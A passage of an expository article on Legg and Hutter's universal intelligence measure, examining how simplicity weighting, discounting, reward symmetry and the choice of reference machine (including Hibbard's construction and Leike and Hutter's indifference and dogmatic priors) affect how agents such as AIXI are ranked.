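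Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge further challenges to universal induction, including Sven Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2023). They defend short programs as accessible, but that defence concerns how an agent should predict. It does not determine which of two imperfect agents is more capable, because each may outperform the other in some environments.

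## How much of the score comes from trivial environments

When each of two agents does better in some environments, the weights determine which has the higher universal intelligence score. Critics object that, under simplicity weighting, environments too simple to test intelligence determine the result. Hibbard points out that, on any reference machine, an agent's performance in a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of its score. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander suggests 100 bits as a level of complexity above which performance hardly counts.

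Hibbard's observation follows from the weights having a finite total. Adding up the weights one environment at a time brings the sum as close as we like to that total after finitely many steps. No value exceeds 1, so the remaining environments can add no more to the score than their combined weight. But this holds for any weights with a finite total over infinitely many environments, including weights that stay equal up to 1,000 bits and only then start to fall. The number of environments needed could be ten or 10^300. Alexander's claim is stronger, and he gives no calculation to support it.

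### Single environments and whole levels

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) estimates that the roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less have about 95 percent of the weight. Slides about the paper, also by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, give 99.6 percent for the 256 environments of 8 bits or less. These figures can't be right. An environment of 4 bits or less has a weight of at least 1/16, so the weights of 16 of them would add up to at least 1, which is the total available for all environments. The same goes for 256 environments of 8 bits or less, since each has a weight of at least 1/256. The percentages fit a machine with only one environment at each level of complexity, where the first four weights, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, add up to 94 percent.

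Finding a level's share requires multiplying the weight of a single environment by the number of environments at that level. A toy code for bit strings shows how much this matters. Each program is a header that gives the string's length m, followed by the string itself. The header is m in binary, preceded by one zero for each binary digit after the first, so a 5-bit string has the header 00101. A machine can count the leading zeros to find how many digits m has, then read m to find where the string ends. The header takes 2⌊log₂ m⌋ + 1 bits, where ⌊log₂ m⌋ is the base-2 logarithm of m rounded down.

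The strings 0 and 1 have two-bit programs and a weight of 1/4 each, so together they hold half the total weight. A single 64-bit string has a 77-bit program and a negligible weight of 2^(−77), but there are 2^64 such strings, and their combined weight is 2^64 × 2^(−77), or 2^(−13). All strings of 64 bits or more hold 1/64 of the total, and all strings of 1,024 bits or more hold 1/1,024. The share held by strings of at least a given length halves when that length doubles, whereas the weight of a single string at least halves with every extra bit.

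A more compact header moves much more weight to long strings. It encodes the number of digits in m by the first method, then lists the digits of m after the leading 1. The two one-bit strings still hold half the weight, but strings of 64 bits or more hold 5/32, ten times as much as before. Programs longer than 100 bits have 1.3 percent of the weight under the first header and 14 percent under the second. Alexander's claim that environments of up to 100 bits determine the score "almost completely" would be fair for the first header but an exaggeration for the second.

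Kolmogorov complexity in effect uses the shortest header possible. The environments with a complexity of about n bits have a combined weight of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, by a counting theorem of algorithmic information theory. Here K(n) is the complexity of the number n itself. As in the toy code, a program can begin with the shortest program for n, which takes K(n) bits, and continue with n − K(n) free bits. The machine runs the first part to work out how many free bits to read. There are 2^(n−K(n)) ways to fill them, and each can define a different environment, for example one that displays those bits as its first observations. Most of these environments have no program much shorter than n bits, so each weighs about 2^(−n) and together they weigh about 2^(−K(n)). The total for all environments of about n bits can't be much larger, because n would then have a description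 shorter than K(n) bits.

For most numbers, K(n) is only a little larger than log₂ n, so the weight of a level falls somewhat faster than 1/n. Some huge numbers have very short programs. If 10^100 has a program of 40 bits, the environments with a complexity of about 10^100 bits together have as much weight as one environment of 40 bits, up to a constant factor. Since there are always larger numbers with short programs, the total weight above level n approaches zero more slowly than any computable function that does so.

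The theorem doesn't determine the share above 100 bits, because the constant factor depends on the reference machine and could be large or small. Sampling can give a rough estimate for one machine. Legg and Veness generated 200,000 valid programs in their version of BF and found that almost 40 percent had ten symbols or fewer, while a significant share had 20 or more. Program length overstates complexity wherever a shorter program defines the same environment, so the true distribution is skewed further towards simple environments. Simple environments have a large share of the weight on this machine, but far less than the 95 percent that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe gave to the first four bits.

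### Complex environments that are easy

Giving weight to high-complexity environments improves the ranking only if those environments distinguish able agents from less able ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe argue that many don't because, as Legg and Hutter also noted, a long program can define an easy environment.

They give three examples. The first environment behaves without any pattern for 1,000 steps and then repeats those steps forever. Its program has to list all 1,000 steps, but an agent with a good memory only needs to notice the repetition. The second gives the same observation and reward at every step except steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, when a complicated formula determines them. After a few thousand steps, an agent has encountered the formula about a dozen times. In the third, one series of n actions leads to a complex world, and every other series leads to a very simple one. An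 agent choosing between two actions at random finds the complex world with a probability of 1 in 2^n, or about one in a million for 20 actions.

The third example also shows how environments combine. If an environment behaves like one small environment when the agent presses A first and like another when it presses B first, its complexity is roughly the sum of theirs. But an agent that presses A first never encounters the second one. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore regard most complex environments as collections of simpler ones, only some of which an agent sees.

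The free bits in the counting theorem raise a similar doubt. They make up nearly all of a typical long program, and whether they separate agents depends on how the environment uses them. If they decide which of two buttons gives a reward in each of 1,000 rounds, every agent earns half the rewards when averaged over all ways of filling in the bits, which have about the same weight. This is the same result as in the no-free-lunch theorems. If the bits are a password of 1,000 digits, practically no agent earns anything. If they form an answer key for questions that keep coming back, an agent with a good memory can learn it and beat a forgetful one. Nobody has calculated how much of the weight at complex levels goes to uses that separate agents.

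Legg and Veness looked through some of their generated environments and found programs of fewer than five symbols uninteresting, while many with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible to them. Seeming incomprehensible is weak evidence that an environment is difficult, since an agent can often earn rewards without understanding most of what it observes.

Even so, ranking agents by their performance in complex environments can give quite a different order from the score. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe plot performance against complexity for four imaginary agents. In very complex environments, agents 1, 3 and 4 all earn 0.2 and agent 2 earns 0.15. Simplicity weighting puts agent 4 first and usually puts agent 1 ahead of agent 3. Agent 2 comes second because of its results in simple environments, despite doing worst in complex ones. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also doubt that an agent that solves every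 environment below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well everywhere. They add that a genius who was clumsy at simple things would get a poor score.

### Early rewards and the look-up table

Discounting also concentrates the score on the first steps in each environment. With a discount factor of 0.95, everything after step 100 accounts for 0.6 percent of the largest possible total. If an agent needs 100 steps to work out a hard task with a weight of 1/64, solving it adds less than 1/10,000 to the agent's score, however well it performs afterward.

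Hibbard noticed that lucky choices at the start of simple environments can count for more than good choices in difficult ones. He argues that if later rewards are discounted the same way in every environment, even the best agents earn almost nothing in sufficiently complex ones, because learning takes longer as complexity increases. He considers measuring value from a later step, or letting the time weights vary with the environment. The first option gives less credit for quick learning, which he wants to count as part of intelligence. The second adds another choice that could affect the ranking.

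Leike and Hutter use the fact that if two policies choose the same actions for the first k steps, their values in any environment differ by at most the share of discounted reward that comes after step k. For a constant discount factor γ, this share is γ^k. With γ = 0.95, a policy that copies AIXI for 90 steps and then presses the same button forever has a value within 0.01 of AIXI's in every environment, so their overall scores also differ by less than 0.01.

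A program can get as close to AIXI's score as one likes by storing AIXI's actions in a look-up table, and the same method works for any other policy. Such a program exists because the table is finite, but this doesn't help anyone build a good agent. If each step has four possible combinations of observation and reward, a table for 90 steps needs about 5 × 10^53 entries, and there is no general method for computing what AIXI would do.

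After step 90, the copy stops responding to anything, yet it outranks every agent that scores at least 0.01 less than AIXI, even those that keep learning for a million steps. A factor of 0.999 extends the necessary table to about 4,600 steps, but the same problem arises after that.

Legg and Hutter's original definition has no discount factor, but a similar argument applies. AIXI's total expected reward in the universal mixture is finite, so for any chosen margin there is a step after which the remaining expected rewards add up to less than that margin. A table that covers the steps before that point scores within the margin of AIXI. Here the number of steps depends on the weights, and some individual environments give nearly all their reward later. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe observe that most environments with bounded rewards give most of them early, because postponing a large part generally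 takes a longer description. Agents then have to collect rewards quickly, before the rewards run out.

### When trivial environments change the order

Some trivial environments are action-insensitive, meaning they give the same reward whatever the agent does. These environments can't change the order of agents, but they shrink the gaps between scores. If they have half the total weight, agents' scores can differ only on the other half.

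Small gaps between scores matter mainly for tests that estimate scores from a sample. If 99 in 100 sampled environments are action-insensitive, an examiner has to run 100 environments on average to find one where the agents' actions affect their scores. Legg and Veness reduced this problem by testing two agents on the same programs and estimating the difference between their scores directly. An action-insensitive program with no random element then contributes zero to the estimate, although running it still takes time.

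Environments that reward a single fixed action are a bigger problem, because they favour some agents over others without testing much. For example, a world might have two buttons, A and B, and four kinds of environment. Environments where the agent's actions don't affect its reward have a weight of 1/2 and give an average reward of 1/2. An environment that rewards only A has a weight of 1/4, and one that rewards only B has a weight of 1/8. A hard task, in which only a specialist gets any reward, has a weight of 1/64. The example omits the remaining weight for simplicity.

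The learner in the table finds the right button quickly enough to earn 0.9 on both button tasks. Another agent always presses A. The specialist masters the hard task and acts at random elsewhere.

| Agent | Action-insensitive (1/2) | Only A pays (1/4) | Only B pays (1/8) | Hard task (1/64) | Score | Score if A and B swap weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
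| Always A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 |
| Specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.453 | 0.453 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

Removing the action-insensitive environments would lower every score by 0.25 without changing the order. But the button tasks rank an agent that never reacts above the specialist. Swapping the weights of A and B drops that same agent below random play, even though its behaviour hasn't changed and neither button is a better test of intelligence.

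If the environment that rewards B had a weight of 1/64 instead of 1/8, even the learner would rank below the agent that always presses A, with a score of 0.489. It would still lose a little by exploring in the heavier environment, and its gain from the lighter one would be too small to make up for that. Such a difference in weight could arise by accident. If a machine represents A by 0 and its memory starts out filled with zeros, a program that rewards B may need an extra instruction. In a language with eight equally likely symbols, one extra symbol divides the weight by eight.

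The example also shows how little the hard task counts among capable learners. An agent that improves from 0.90 to 0.95 on both button tasks gains 0.019, while a perfect result on the hard task adds 0.016. Responding slightly faster to trivial puzzles therefore raises the score more than mastering a task that defeats every other agent. This failure of the merit test doesn't depend on luck.

It is still unclear how common uninformative environments are on a real reference machine. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe believe many or most simple environments ignore the agent's actions, but give no count. Legg and Veness discarded programs that had no instruction to read input or no instruction to write output. A program that never reads input can't respond to actions, so this rule removed the most obvious cases before testing. Legg and Veness don't report how many programs the rule removed, or how many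 of the remaining ones read the agent's actions without using them.

Actions probably mattered in a good part of the programs that gave substantial positive or negative rewards, judging from one of their technical results. They ran each program twice, once with the signs of all its rewards reversed, because averaging the two runs can reduce sampling error. In an action-insensitive program, the two results cancel for every agent. If such programs had supplied nearly all the rewards, averaging would have greatly reduced the error for every agent they tested. It did so only for the random agent. For the others, the improvement was usually smaller than a factor of 1.5. We can't conclude anything from this about programs whose rewards were always zero.

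### Filtering out uninformative environments

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed two filters. The first keeps only reward-sensitive environments. Whatever the agent has done so far, it must have two possible sequences of actions, equally long and no longer than n actions, that lead to different total rewards. An environment that always gives the same reward fails this condition, and so does one where the agent can reach a point after which its actions no longer affect its reward.

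They considered a stricter condition, ergodicity, which requires that an agent can always get back to any observation. They rejected it because many real environments contain mistakes that can't be undone, and because agents that can undo every mistake have less reason to think ahead. In a reward-sensitive environment, an agent may make a mistake it can't undo, but it must still be able to improve its rewards afterwards.

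The filter excludes some demanding tasks along with the trivial ones. Draughts fails the condition because a player can reach a position in which every move loses against good play, so the result is the same whatever the player does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest changing the scoring so that losing after 45 moves is better than losing after 25. Legg and Hutter's game with the gun fails too, because a player who has been shot can't earn anything more. Many dangers are like this, and a measure that left them out would no longer test whether an agent can avoid irreversible mistakes.

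Checking the condition is also impossible in general. An environment could run another program in the background, reward button A while that program is running, and give a constant reward once it stops. This environment is reward-sensitive only if the background program never stops, so a general check would solve the halting problem. The alternative is to construct suitable environments from the start. Hernández-Orallo's *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence* (2010) defines a class of environments that a program can generate automatically and whose complexity it can compute, all meant to discriminate between agents. But the designer of the class then decides what the test contains, whereas Legg and Hutter wanted to include every computable environment.

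The filter does not remove the button tasks. An environment that rewards A at every step is reward-sensitive even when n is 1, because pressing A always earns more reward than pressing B.

The second filter admits only balanced environments, in which rewards range from −1 to 1 and a random agent's expected total reward is 0. This excludes environments that reward almost any behaviour and those that punish almost any behaviour. It also makes 0 the baseline for scores. Without the filter, a random agent in an undiscounted test keeps accumulating positive rewards, so its score rises with the length of the test even though it has learned nothing.

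Difficult tasks can still qualify if the penalty for failure is small. If random play succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 1/999 for failure give it an average score of zero. But this adjustment changes how much each task contributes to the overall score, and the examiner has to make it separately for every environment.

Balancing an environment doesn't prevent a fixed policy from beating chance either. In an example by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, a robot has three buttons, each below a cell. One cell holds a white ball and another holds a black ball. The robot earns 1 for pressing the button below the white ball, −1 for the button below the black ball and 0 for the third. Four arrangements of the balls occur equally often. The white ball is above the first button in two of them, and the black ball is never above it. A robot that always presses the first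 button therefore averages 1/2, while always pressing either of the others averages −1/4. The environment is balanced because random play averages 0, yet a robot can do much better than chance without ever looking at the balls.

### Cancelling luck with reversed rewards

Reward symmetry deals with lucky fixed policies by pairing each environment with a copy of equal weight in which rewards and punishments are swapped. Legg and Veness's test did this with a sign bit. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the swap replaces each reward r with 1 − r. Leike and Hutter consider it natural to choose such a symmetric prior, so that random play scores exactly 1/2.

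Alexander and Hutter (2021) worked out the general theory in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and defined a dual for every environment and every agent. The dual environment behaves like the original, but with the sign of every reward reversed. The dual agent acts as the original would if the sign of every reward it received were reversed. If an agent earns a total reward of 0.7 in an environment, its dual earns −0.7 in the dual environment, because the two interactions are identical apart from the signs of the rewards.

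A reference machine is symmetric if every environment has the same complexity as its dual. Alexander and Hutter prove that such machines exist by modifying an ordinary one. Every program on the new machine must begin with a bit that tells the machine whether to run the rest of the program as usual or with reversed rewards. Every program for an environment therefore has a counterpart of the same length for the dual environment. Symmetry implies that an agent and its dual have opposite scores.

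An agent that ignores rewards acts the same when their signs are reversed, so it is its own dual. Its score must therefore equal its own negative, which makes it 0. This is true of both the agent that always presses A and the random agent. Such an agent loses in the dual environment whatever it earns by luck in the original.

Suppose that in the example with two buttons, the right button gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. The environment that rewards B is then the dual of the environment that rewards A, so the two must have equal weight, which is 3/16 each if their combined weight is still 3/8. An agent that always presses A scores 3/16 in one and −3/16 in the other, for a total of 0. It therefore no longer beats random play on these tasks. The learner, whose 0.9 becomes 0.8 on the new scale, still scores 0.3 from the two together.

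Alexander and Hutter also give an informal argument for the symmetry. Imagine an agent that tosses a coin at the start of each environment to decide whether to act as some agent or as that agent's dual. Swapping heads and tails turns the coin-tossing agent into its own dual, but surely shouldn't affect its intelligence. Suppose an agent can have the same score as its dual only if that score is 0. Then the coin-tossing agent must score 0. Since its score is the average of the original agent's score and the dual's, one of those scores must be the negative of the other. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) adds that a weaker and a stronger form of the symmetry condition are equivalent, and presents this as some reason to consider symmetry desirable in a reference machine.

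The remedy makes the measure less able to distinguish between agents. All policies that ignore rewards get the same score, however sophisticated they are. If Deep Blue plays for checkmate whatever rewards it receives, it scores exactly 0, the same as random play, because for every environment that rewards winning at chess, an equally weighted one rewards losing. This is defensible if intelligence means pursuing whatever goal the rewards set, but harder to accept for anyone who thinks a strong chess program is at least slightly more intelligent than one that moves at random.

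An agent that reliably collects punishments gets a negative score, well below random play, although it needs as much skill as one that reliably collects rewards. Alexander and Hutter compare it to a person who gets every question wrong on a true-or-false test. They consider ignoring the sign of the score, which would put such an agent near the top. But they regard the signed and unsigned scores as equally valid, although the two can rank the same agents in opposite orders. The signed score measures performance, while the unsigned score measures the ability to push rewards to an extreme in either direction.

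Allowing punishments also creates technical problems, because a total reward may not exist. If an environment alternates between 1 and −1 forever, the running total never settles, so Alexander and Hutter have to exclude it. They also construct a symmetric machine on which no program can determine, from an agent's description, whether the agent's score is positive or negative. They leave open whether any symmetric machine avoids this problem. On a machine without symmetry, an examiner can easily make every score positive by giving most of the weight to an environment that always gives a reward of 1.

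Symmetry cancels luck completely only for agents that ignore rewards. With three or more actions, a learner has to try them in some order, and it can still benefit if that order suits the environments with the most weight. Alexander and Hutter outline a further condition, under which relabelling the actions leaves the complexity of every environment unchanged. An agent that tries action A first then scores the same as an otherwise identical agent that tries B first. They note that any machine can be modified to satisfy this condition too.

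None of these changes gives hard tasks more weight relative to simple ones that an agent can learn. In the example, the faster learner would still gain more from the button tasks than from mastering the hard one. For this reason, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe turned to adaptive testing, in which environments become more complex as the agent succeeds.

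## How the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking

In the example with two buttons, swapping the weights of two trivial environments moved one agent from second place to last. The weights depend on the reference machine, so changing the machine can have the same effect. In 2008, Hibbard showed how to construct, for any computable environment and any ε > 0, a reference machine on which every agent's score is half its value in that environment, plus a remainder smaller than ε.

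### A machine built around one environment

Hibbard starts with an ordinary universal machine and a whole number n. On his new machine, the one-bit program "1" runs the chosen environment. If a program begins with n + 1 zeros, the machine skips them and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. All other programs run forever without producing anything. The new machine is still universal because it can run any program for the ordinary machine with n + 1 zeros added in front.

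The chosen environment now has a complexity of 1 bit and a weight of 1/2, while the complexity of every other environment rises by n + 1 bits. If n is 10, the other environments have a combined weight of at most 1/2,048. So if two agents' values in the chosen environment differ by more than 1/1,024, the agent with the higher value there ranks higher, whatever the two agents do elsewhere.

Even AIXI can lose its lead this way. Hibbard points out that an environment can contain a finite table of AIXI's first actions and withhold reward from AIXI at each of those steps, while giving another agent full reward. If the table covers 90 steps and the discount factor is 0.95, AIXI's value is below 0.01, and the value of a rival that always acts differently is above 0.99. On the machine built around this environment, the rival scores at least 0.495 and AIXI about 0.005 at most. This doesn't contradict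 AIXI's top score, which holds only on its own machine.

The same method can put any two agents in either order if they ever choose differently after the same history and rewards after the first such point still count. Leike and Hutter describe an environment that replays this history, then gives full reward forever to an agent that makes the first agent's choice and no reward to any other. The environment has a finite description, so Hibbard's method gives a machine on which the first agent ranks higher. Rewarding the second agent's choice instead gives a machine with the opposite order.

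The invariance theorem doesn't prevent this reversal. Under the theorem, changing the machine changes complexity by at most a constant c, so each weight changes by a factor of at most 2^c. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that researchers in algorithmic information theory usually treat the choice of machine as largely insignificant because of this bound, and prove only theorems that hold on all universal machines. But c can be any size, and for Hibbard's machine it is at least n + 1 bits.

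Legg and Hutter had discussed limiting the complexity of the reference machine. Hibbard concluded that some restriction is necessary, because without one the measure can be biased towards any environment.

### Adding an environment to a universal mixture

Leike and Hutter (2015) work with a more general method. A universal mixture needs a positive weight for every computable environment, and the weights can add up to at most 1. Take any such mixture ξ, multiply all its weights by a positive number q, and add an extra weight q′ to any environment ρ. Every environment still has a positive weight, so the result is still a universal mixture as long as q + q′ is at most 1. (Both numbers have to be rational, so that a program can work with them.)

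An agent's new score is q times its old score plus q′ times its value in ρ. With q = 0.001 and q′ = 0.999, the new score depends almost entirely on performance in ρ. An environment that had a weight of one thousandth now has a weight of one millionth, as if its program were about ten bits longer.

A weight of 0.999 isn't possible under Legg and Hutter's original formula, which counts only the shortest program for each environment. On a universal machine that program has at least one bit, so no environment can weigh more than 1/2. Leike and Hutter also allow an environment's weight to include all the programs that produce it. Under that rule, Hibbard's machine can give its chosen environment a weight close to 1 if its unused programs also run that environment, an alternative he mentions. The limit of 1/2 does little to protect the ranking, because the machine can still make all the other weights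 arbitrarily small.

### A machine on which every agent ties

Leike and Hutter's first bad mixture, the indifference prior, gives every policy the same score. They assume agents have a lifetime of m steps, so rewards after step m don't count. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The new reference machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key and runs the rest of the program on the original machine. At each step, the program receives the agent's action unchanged if the key's bit for that step is 0, and the other action if it is 1.

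With a lifetime of two steps, the possible keys are 00, 01, 10 and 11, all with the same weight. If an agent chooses 0 and then 1, the original program receives 01, 00, 11 or 10, depending on the key. If it chooses 1 both times, the program receives 11, 10, 01 or 00. These are the same four sequences with the same weights, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward. An agent that adapts to what it sees does no better, because its observations contain no information about the next bit of the key. The one-time pad in cryptography hides messages in the same way. For more than two actions, the key shifts each action along a cycle instead of swapping it.

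When actions are relabelled the same way throughout the game, as in the cases Alexander and Hutter consider, an agent can still learn which button gives reward. Under the indifference prior, the labels change independently at every step, so nothing the agent learns can help it choose.

Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, even its shortest program is longer than 1,000 bits. The machine must also be designed for a particular lifetime, because an agent that lives longer can act effectively after the key ends. With ordinary discounting, rewards never stop counting entirely, but the machine can still bring all scores close together. At a discount factor of 0.95, a key of 90 bits keeps all agents within 0.01 of one another, so the measure almost completely fails the separation test.

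### A threat that AIXI never tests

The second bad mixture, the dogmatic prior, can make AIXI follow almost any policy. Take any policy π that a program can compute. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like the original mixture ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. At the agent's first departure from π, rewards stop forever, which they call going to hell. The new mixture is

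ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

AIXI starts with far more credence in ν than in ξ. As long as it follows π, both make the same predictions, so no observation can shift its credence from one to the other. Its credence stays at 1/(1+ε) in ν and ε/(1+ε) in ξ, or about 99 percent and 1 percent if ε is 0.01.

At each step, AIXI compares following π with departing from it. Following π has the same expected value under ν as under ξ. Departing earns nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), or about 0.0099. As long as the expected value of π stays above 0.01, AIXI's only optimal action is the one π would take, so it never makes the departure that would show the threat is false.

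Suppose the policy is to always press A, which gives a reward of 0.05 per step in the actual environment, while B gives 1. AIXI can learn A's reward from experience, but it will still press A forever if the expected value of continuing stays above 0.01. Leike and Hutter give a similar example in prediction. If the chosen policy gets only every third bit of a sequence right, AIXI can keep following it for an average reward of 1/3, although random guesses would average 1/2. AIXI may abandon the policy if the expected value of continuing becomes very low, because it then risks losing little reward.

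The threat can also be spread across many environments. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives every environment a counterpart that behaves identically while the agent follows π and gives no reward after the agent first departs from π. Each original environment keeps a share ε of its weight, and its counterpart gets the rest. Hibbard wanted a measure to depend on performance in a large number of environments, but this construction shows that such a requirement would not be enough to exclude dogmatic priors.

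*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of AIXI and related agents, includes a small version of the dogmatic prior. An agent starts in the corner of a simulated maze and assigns a high probability, though less than 1, to the neighbouring squares being traps. It expects to lose 5 points per step forever if it enters a trap, but only 1 point per step if it waits. The maze contains no traps, but the agent stays in the corner throughout and never earns a positive reward. The programmer chose the false belief in advance, so the experiment illustrates how an expected penalty can stop an agent from exploring, but it is not evidence that ordinary reference machines produce such beliefs.

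### Opposite scores for the same policy

AIXI's ability to abandon a very poor policy barely limits the effect on the ranking. Because of discounting, behaviour after some step k hardly affects an agent's value, and only finitely many histories are possible before then. In each of them, π still has positive expected future reward, because some environments that fit the history give reward later. If ε is smaller than the lowest of these expectations, AIXI follows π through all k steps. Leike and Hutter conclude that for any computable policy and any margin, there is a universal mixture whose AIXI has a value within that margin of the policy's value in every environment.

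They use this first to show that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum on another. An agent that minimises expected reward under the universal mixture has the lowest possible score, and by the look-up table argument, a program can get arbitrarily close to that score. A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow this program, which gives it the top score on its own machine and nearly the lowest on the original one.

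The same argument shows that any computable policy, even one that does nothing, can score within ε of the maximum on some reference machine. On a machine where AIXI copies the policy closely enough, the two have nearly the same score, and AIXI's score is the maximum for that machine.

Leike and Hutter also start with a given AIXI and rig the measure against it. This proof doesn't need the dogmatic prior. Let a be the action that AIXI takes first, and let ν be an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the first action is a, and 1 forever if it is anything else. In the new mixture, ν has an extra weight of 1 − ε and the old mixture has a weight of ε. If Υ is the old score, Υ′ the new one and π any policy that starts with a different action, then

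Υ′(AIXI) = (1 − ε) · 0 + ε · Υ(AIXI) ≤ ε

Υ′(π) = (1 − ε) · 1 + ε · Υ(π) ≥ 1 − ε

If there are only two actions, one of two machines must be rigged against AIXI in this way, even if nobody can compute which action AIXI takes first.

To see how large the reversals can be, suppose that AIXI scores 0.8 on the original machine and an agent that does nothing scores 0.3. Suppose also that AIXI begins by pressing a button. With ε = 0.01, the formulas give these scores:

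| Agent | Original mixture | Rigged against AIXI's first action | Dogmatic prior for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI built on the original mixture | 0.800 | 0.008 | 0.004 |
| Does nothing | 0.300 | 0.993 | 0.152 |

AIXI behaves the same way in all three columns. In the last column, its first press forfeits all reward in the environment with the largest weight, which AIXI does not take into account when choosing its actions. An inactive agent meets that environment's condition for reward without having to learn anything.

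In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, one first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to a reward of 0 forever. This environment gets an extra weight of 0.999, and the original mixture gets the remaining 0.001. An agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and an agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001. Leike and Hutter concluded that no policy scores in between. Leike later restricted this to deterministic policies, since an agent that tosses a coin to choose its first action scores about 1/2. For agents that don't randomise, the first action decides whether they score high or low, and they have no way to choose it wisely. Everything else they can do affects their scores by at most 0.001, so this measure badly fails the merit test.

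### Why prediction survives a change of machine

A change of machine does much less harm to a predictor. Leike shows that a predictor based on the universal mixture makes at most about 1.4 errors for each bit of a program that generates the sequence. For a 100-bit program, the limit is 138 errors over an infinite sequence. If another machine needs 1,000 more bits for the same sequence, the limit rises to about 1,525. The predictor may do badly for a long time, and nobody can guarantee its performance over a fixed period on every machine, but it will eventually stop making mistakes on any of them.

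A predictor sees the next bit whether or not its prediction was correct, so a hypothesis that gives a high probability to the wrong bit loses credence as soon as the right one appears. An agent's actions, by contrast, determine what it observes. In the banknote game, a player who always answers "No" never sees what would happen if it answered "Yes".

AIXI does learn to predict the results of its own behaviour. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates a theorem that goes back to David Blackwell and Lester Dubins in 1962. If the true environment has a positive weight in the mixture, the agent's predictions converge to the true probabilities under any policy it follows, even if the environment keeps changing. Leike shows that the agent's estimate of its own policy's value therefore becomes accurate. The theorem doesn't cover actions the agent never takes, so under a dogmatic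 prior AIXI can correctly estimate that its policy gets little reward while remaining completely wrong about the alternatives.

The effect of expected punishment also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Leike and Hutter note that if AIXI maximizes only the next reward, it succeeds at sequence prediction on any reference machine, because punishments that would come later don't affect its choices. Dogmatic priors therefore work only on an agent that plans ahead, which is normally considered a sign of intelligence.

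AIXI can fail to explore even without a dogmatic prior. Leike describes a result by Laurent Orseau, who called it the "good enough effect". Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other begins a long stretch without reward. After some time, AIXI stops trying the second action, whichever universal mixture it uses. Another environment is identical until then, but afterwards gives full reward at the end of the stretch. In that environment, AIXI never finds the better reward and keeps falling short of the best possible value by 1/2. AIXI still has the top score on its own machine, because the score averages over environments and doesn't require success in each one.

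Other agents can overcome their initial credences by exploring more. An agent using Thompson sampling picks an environment at random according to its current credences, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. Leike proved that the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible value approaches zero in every environment in the class, whatever positive weights it starts with. But in environments with irreversible mistakes, an agent with this sort of guarantee has to try actions that might be traps to find out whether they lead to something valuable.

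More exploration doesn't make the ranking stable. Thompson sampling's guarantee covers only long-run behavior, but early rewards dominate a discounted score. In the mazes of *AIXIjs*, Thompson sampling didn't find the source of reward within the first 50 steps in any of 50 runs. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards from those steps make up 92 percent of the largest possible total. Thompson sampling also has to choose a first action, and a measure can put most of its weight on an environment that punishes the most likely choice.

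The contrast between prediction and action therefore explains only why an AIXI built on a bad machine doesn't recover with experience. Hibbard's construction and the measure rigged against AIXI don't depend on a failure to learn, because they leave the agents as they are and change only the weights of the environments. A ranking of predictors by their average early accuracy over many sequences would have the same weakness, since someone could put most of the weight on a sequence that one predictor gets right and another gets wrong. A predictor's rank under such an average can change with the machine even though the predictor still succeeds in the long run.

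### Bad machines and ordinary machines

Leike and Hutter's theorems show that for every computable policy there is a machine that ranks it near the top, and for every deterministic AIXI there is a machine that ranks it near the bottom. Both results allow the machine to be chosen after the policy. They don't show that any particular machine, such as one based on an ordinary programming language, gives a bad ranking, or that two ordinary machines disagree about any pair of agents people care about.

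Leike and Hutter say that the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors should count as unnatural, but they still call Legg and Hutter's measure "entirely subjective". This is accurate if every universal machine is equally acceptable, because then the order of any two agents that behave differently depends on the choice of machine. Someone who accepts only some machines can avoid this conclusion, but needs a reason for the restriction from outside the definition of the score.

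Hutter wrote in 2005 that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal. Leike answers that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence until someone finds new arguments for its optimality. No other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI "under this prior", as Genewein and colleagues put it, but the claim holds only with that condition. The condition is easy to overlook when the prior is called universal, since universality requires a prior to include every computable environment but doesn't determine how much weight each one gets.

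When two reference machines are fairly similar, the invariance theorem guarantees that some parts of the ranking are the same on both. Suppose that one agent outscores another on one machine, and that no environment's complexity differs by more than c bits on the other. The first agent's lead is its total weighted gains in the environments where it does better, minus its total weighted losses in those where it does worse. Switching machines can at most divide the gains by 2^c and multiply the losses by 2^c, so the order is certain to stay the same if the gains are more than 4^c times the losses.

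In the example with two buttons, the learner gains 0.1125 over the agent that always presses A in the environment that rewards B, and loses 0.025 in the one that rewards A. The gains are 4.5 times the losses, which guarantees the order if the machines differ by at most one bit, but not if they differ by two. For a difference of ten bits, the gains would have to be about a million times the losses. The order may still hold with a smaller ratio, because changing machines may shift most weights in the same direction. But the invariance theorem alone can guarantee the order of two agents only if the machines are very similar or one agent does better in almost all the environments that carry substantial weight.

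## Attempts to find a natural reference machine

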